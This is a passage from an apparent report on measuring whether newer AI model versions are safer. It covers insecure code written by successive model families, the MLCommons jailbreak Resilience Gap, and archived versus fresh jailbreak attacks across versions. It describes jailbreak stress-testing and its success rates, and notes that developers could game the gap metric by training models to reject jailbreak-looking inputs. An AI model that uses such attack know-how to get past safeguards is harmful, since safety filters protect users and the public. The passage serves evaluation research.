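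The number of versions compared also matters. Someone who compared only the first and third releases would conclude that the Qwen, Z.ai and Moonshot families had improved, and miss the deterioration in between. A company that upgraded from the first release to the second could have ended up with less secure code, regardless of the long-term trend.

The choice of measure can also change the conclusion. Between Google's first and third releases, the share of programs that worked rose from 69% to 94%, and the share that both worked and were secure rose by about as much. Google's models became safer by that second measure, but the share of programs that worked and had a security flaw barely changed.

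Cannavale and colleagues had earlier used the same tasks on GPT, Claude and Llama models and concluded that models were becoming smarter but not safer. The two studies had similar results for GPT, with the one-try gap falling from 36 points to 14 in the earlier study and from 30 to 13 in the later one. The results differ mainly for downloadable models. Cannavale's team found no significant improvement in Llama, the only downloadable family they tested, but one family was too narrow a basis for a general claim. Santos de Moura and colleagues tested five other downloadable families and found that all of them improved.

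Some newer models did worse on particular flaws even though the overall gap had improved. OpenAI had the largest overall improvement with one try, but its newest models were worse than its first ones at avoiding a common memory error. The newest large models from Google, OpenAI and DeepSeek were more likely than earlier models to write search functions that an attacker could overload. This was because the earlier functions searched for plain text, while the newer ones let the user supply a complex search pattern, which can take an enormous amount of time to match.

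Some of these flaws were tested with only one or two tasks, so the regressions may not extend to other programs. The overall improvement may also be overstated, because the tasks are older than most of the models and could have been in their training data. Having the tasks in the training data would not explain why some flaws became more common.

### What a paired baseline adds

MLCommons sends each harmful request to a model in plain form and then again inside several different jailbreaks. The Resilience Gap is the resulting rise in the share of unsafe responses. If *B* is the unsafe rate for plain requests and *G* is the Resilience Gap, the unsafe rate under attack is *A* = *B* + *G*, and the change between two versions is

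$$A_2 - A_1 = (B_2 - B_1) + (G_2 - G_1)$$

A tester can separate a change in how the model handles plain requests from a change in how much the attacks add. In Mitra's figures, the rise of 14.7 points from Gemma 2 to Gemma 3 consists of 6.1 points on plain requests and 8.6 points added by the search. This split is approximate because the plain requests and the search's archives covered different mixes of harm.

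The Resilience Gap can't replace the two rates it is calculated from. Suppose Folio-2 gives unsafe responses to 4% of plain requests and 20% of attacks, and Folio-3 does so for 12% of plain requests and 20% of attacks. The gap has halved, from 16 points to 8, but Folio-3 is no safer under attack and is less safe on plain requests. If Folio-3's rates were instead 1% and 17%, the gap would still be 16 points, even though Folio-3 would be safer than Folio-2 in both conditions.

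The gap between unsafe rates with and without attacks depends strongly on the baseline. In the MLCommons test, the unsafe rate for violent crimes rose from 1.56% to 16.67% under attack, while the rate for sexual content fell from 20.31% to 17.67%. The rates under attack were almost the same, but models had refused more of the plain requests about violent crimes, so the attacks had more refusals to overcome.

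These baselines are also less precise than the rates under attack, because MLCommons makes several attack prompts from each plain request. Each baseline is calculated from 192 responses (24 plain requests per type of harm, sent to eight models), so a rate of 1.56% is three unsafe responses. A comparison between two versions would have only 24 responses per model for each type of harm, far too few to detect anything but a very large change. Maple and colleagues plan to enlarge this part of the test.

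A low or negative gap is hard to interpret. Gemma 4 31B gave fewer unsafe responses under MLCommons's attacks than to plain requests, but Mitra's search raised the success rate against the same model from 4.6% to 12.3%. This is probably because the MLCommons attacks are fixed in advance and don't adapt to the target. Maple and colleagues also point out that a developer can lower the gap by training a model to reject anything that looks like a jailbreak. Testing the model with harmless requests in the same forms would reveal this.

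MLCommons has not yet used the gap to compare two versions of one model under the same conditions. Its average gap fell from 19.8 points to 7.57 in version 1.0, but the two releases tested different models. The three smaller models in version 1.0 averaged about 21 points, close to the earlier average, so the low overall result comes from the five larger ones, which must have averaged about zero.

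### Whether the findings conflict

The next table sets the comparisons of attacks against the three senses of "safer".

| Change of version | Archived attacks | Fresh attacks | Categories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 to Gemma 3 | Fewer succeed | More succeed | Five of seven worse |
| Gemma 3 to Gemma 4 | Fewer succeed | Fewer succeed | Copyright worse, but very uncertain |
| Opus 4.8 to Fable 5 | Not tested | Fewer succeed | Information and politics slightly worse, within chance |
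| Fable 5 to Fable 5.1 | Not tested | More succeed, with a new attacking model | Nine of ten worse |
| Older to newer Llama and GPT models | Fewer generally succeed | Not tested | No trend reported |

Most of the apparent disagreement arises because the studies did not run the same kind of attack on the same versions. JailMeter found that newer models resist older attacks, while Mitra found that Gemma 3 was easier to break with a new search. These findings are compatible because Gemma 3 also resisted attacks developed on Gemma 2.

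The time span also differs, since JailMeter covers several years of releases while Franco compares neighbouring ones. Safety can improve over several years even if some releases are less safe than the ones before them, as happened with Gemma and with the code written by Qwen and Z.ai models. Someone deciding whether to install an upgrade therefore needs to know that the next version may be less safe.

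The reason attacks succeed less often on newer models in JailMeter's test is still disputed. The newer models may be more robust in general, or the old prompts may merely fit the old models better. Running each of the 11 attack methods afresh on all 12 models, with the same budget and judge, would distinguish these explanations. If the newer models are more robust, the new attacks should also succeed less often on them. Otherwise, the drop should shrink or disappear.

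A test can also be too hard or too easy to separate two versions. FAR.AI's *AI Security Leaderboard* found no universal jailbreak for the latest Claude and GPT models or for their predecessors, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. This doesn't establish that the newer and older models are equally safe, because the count leaves out any weakness below the 75% threshold for a universal jailbreak. Franco's two attacks produced 902 confirmed harmful responses from Opus 4.8, each of which needed to work only on its own goal. The leaderboard's result is useful to someone worried about a single prompt that works across a whole area of misuse, but once two versions both score zero, the test can detect a later version getting worse but not an improvement.
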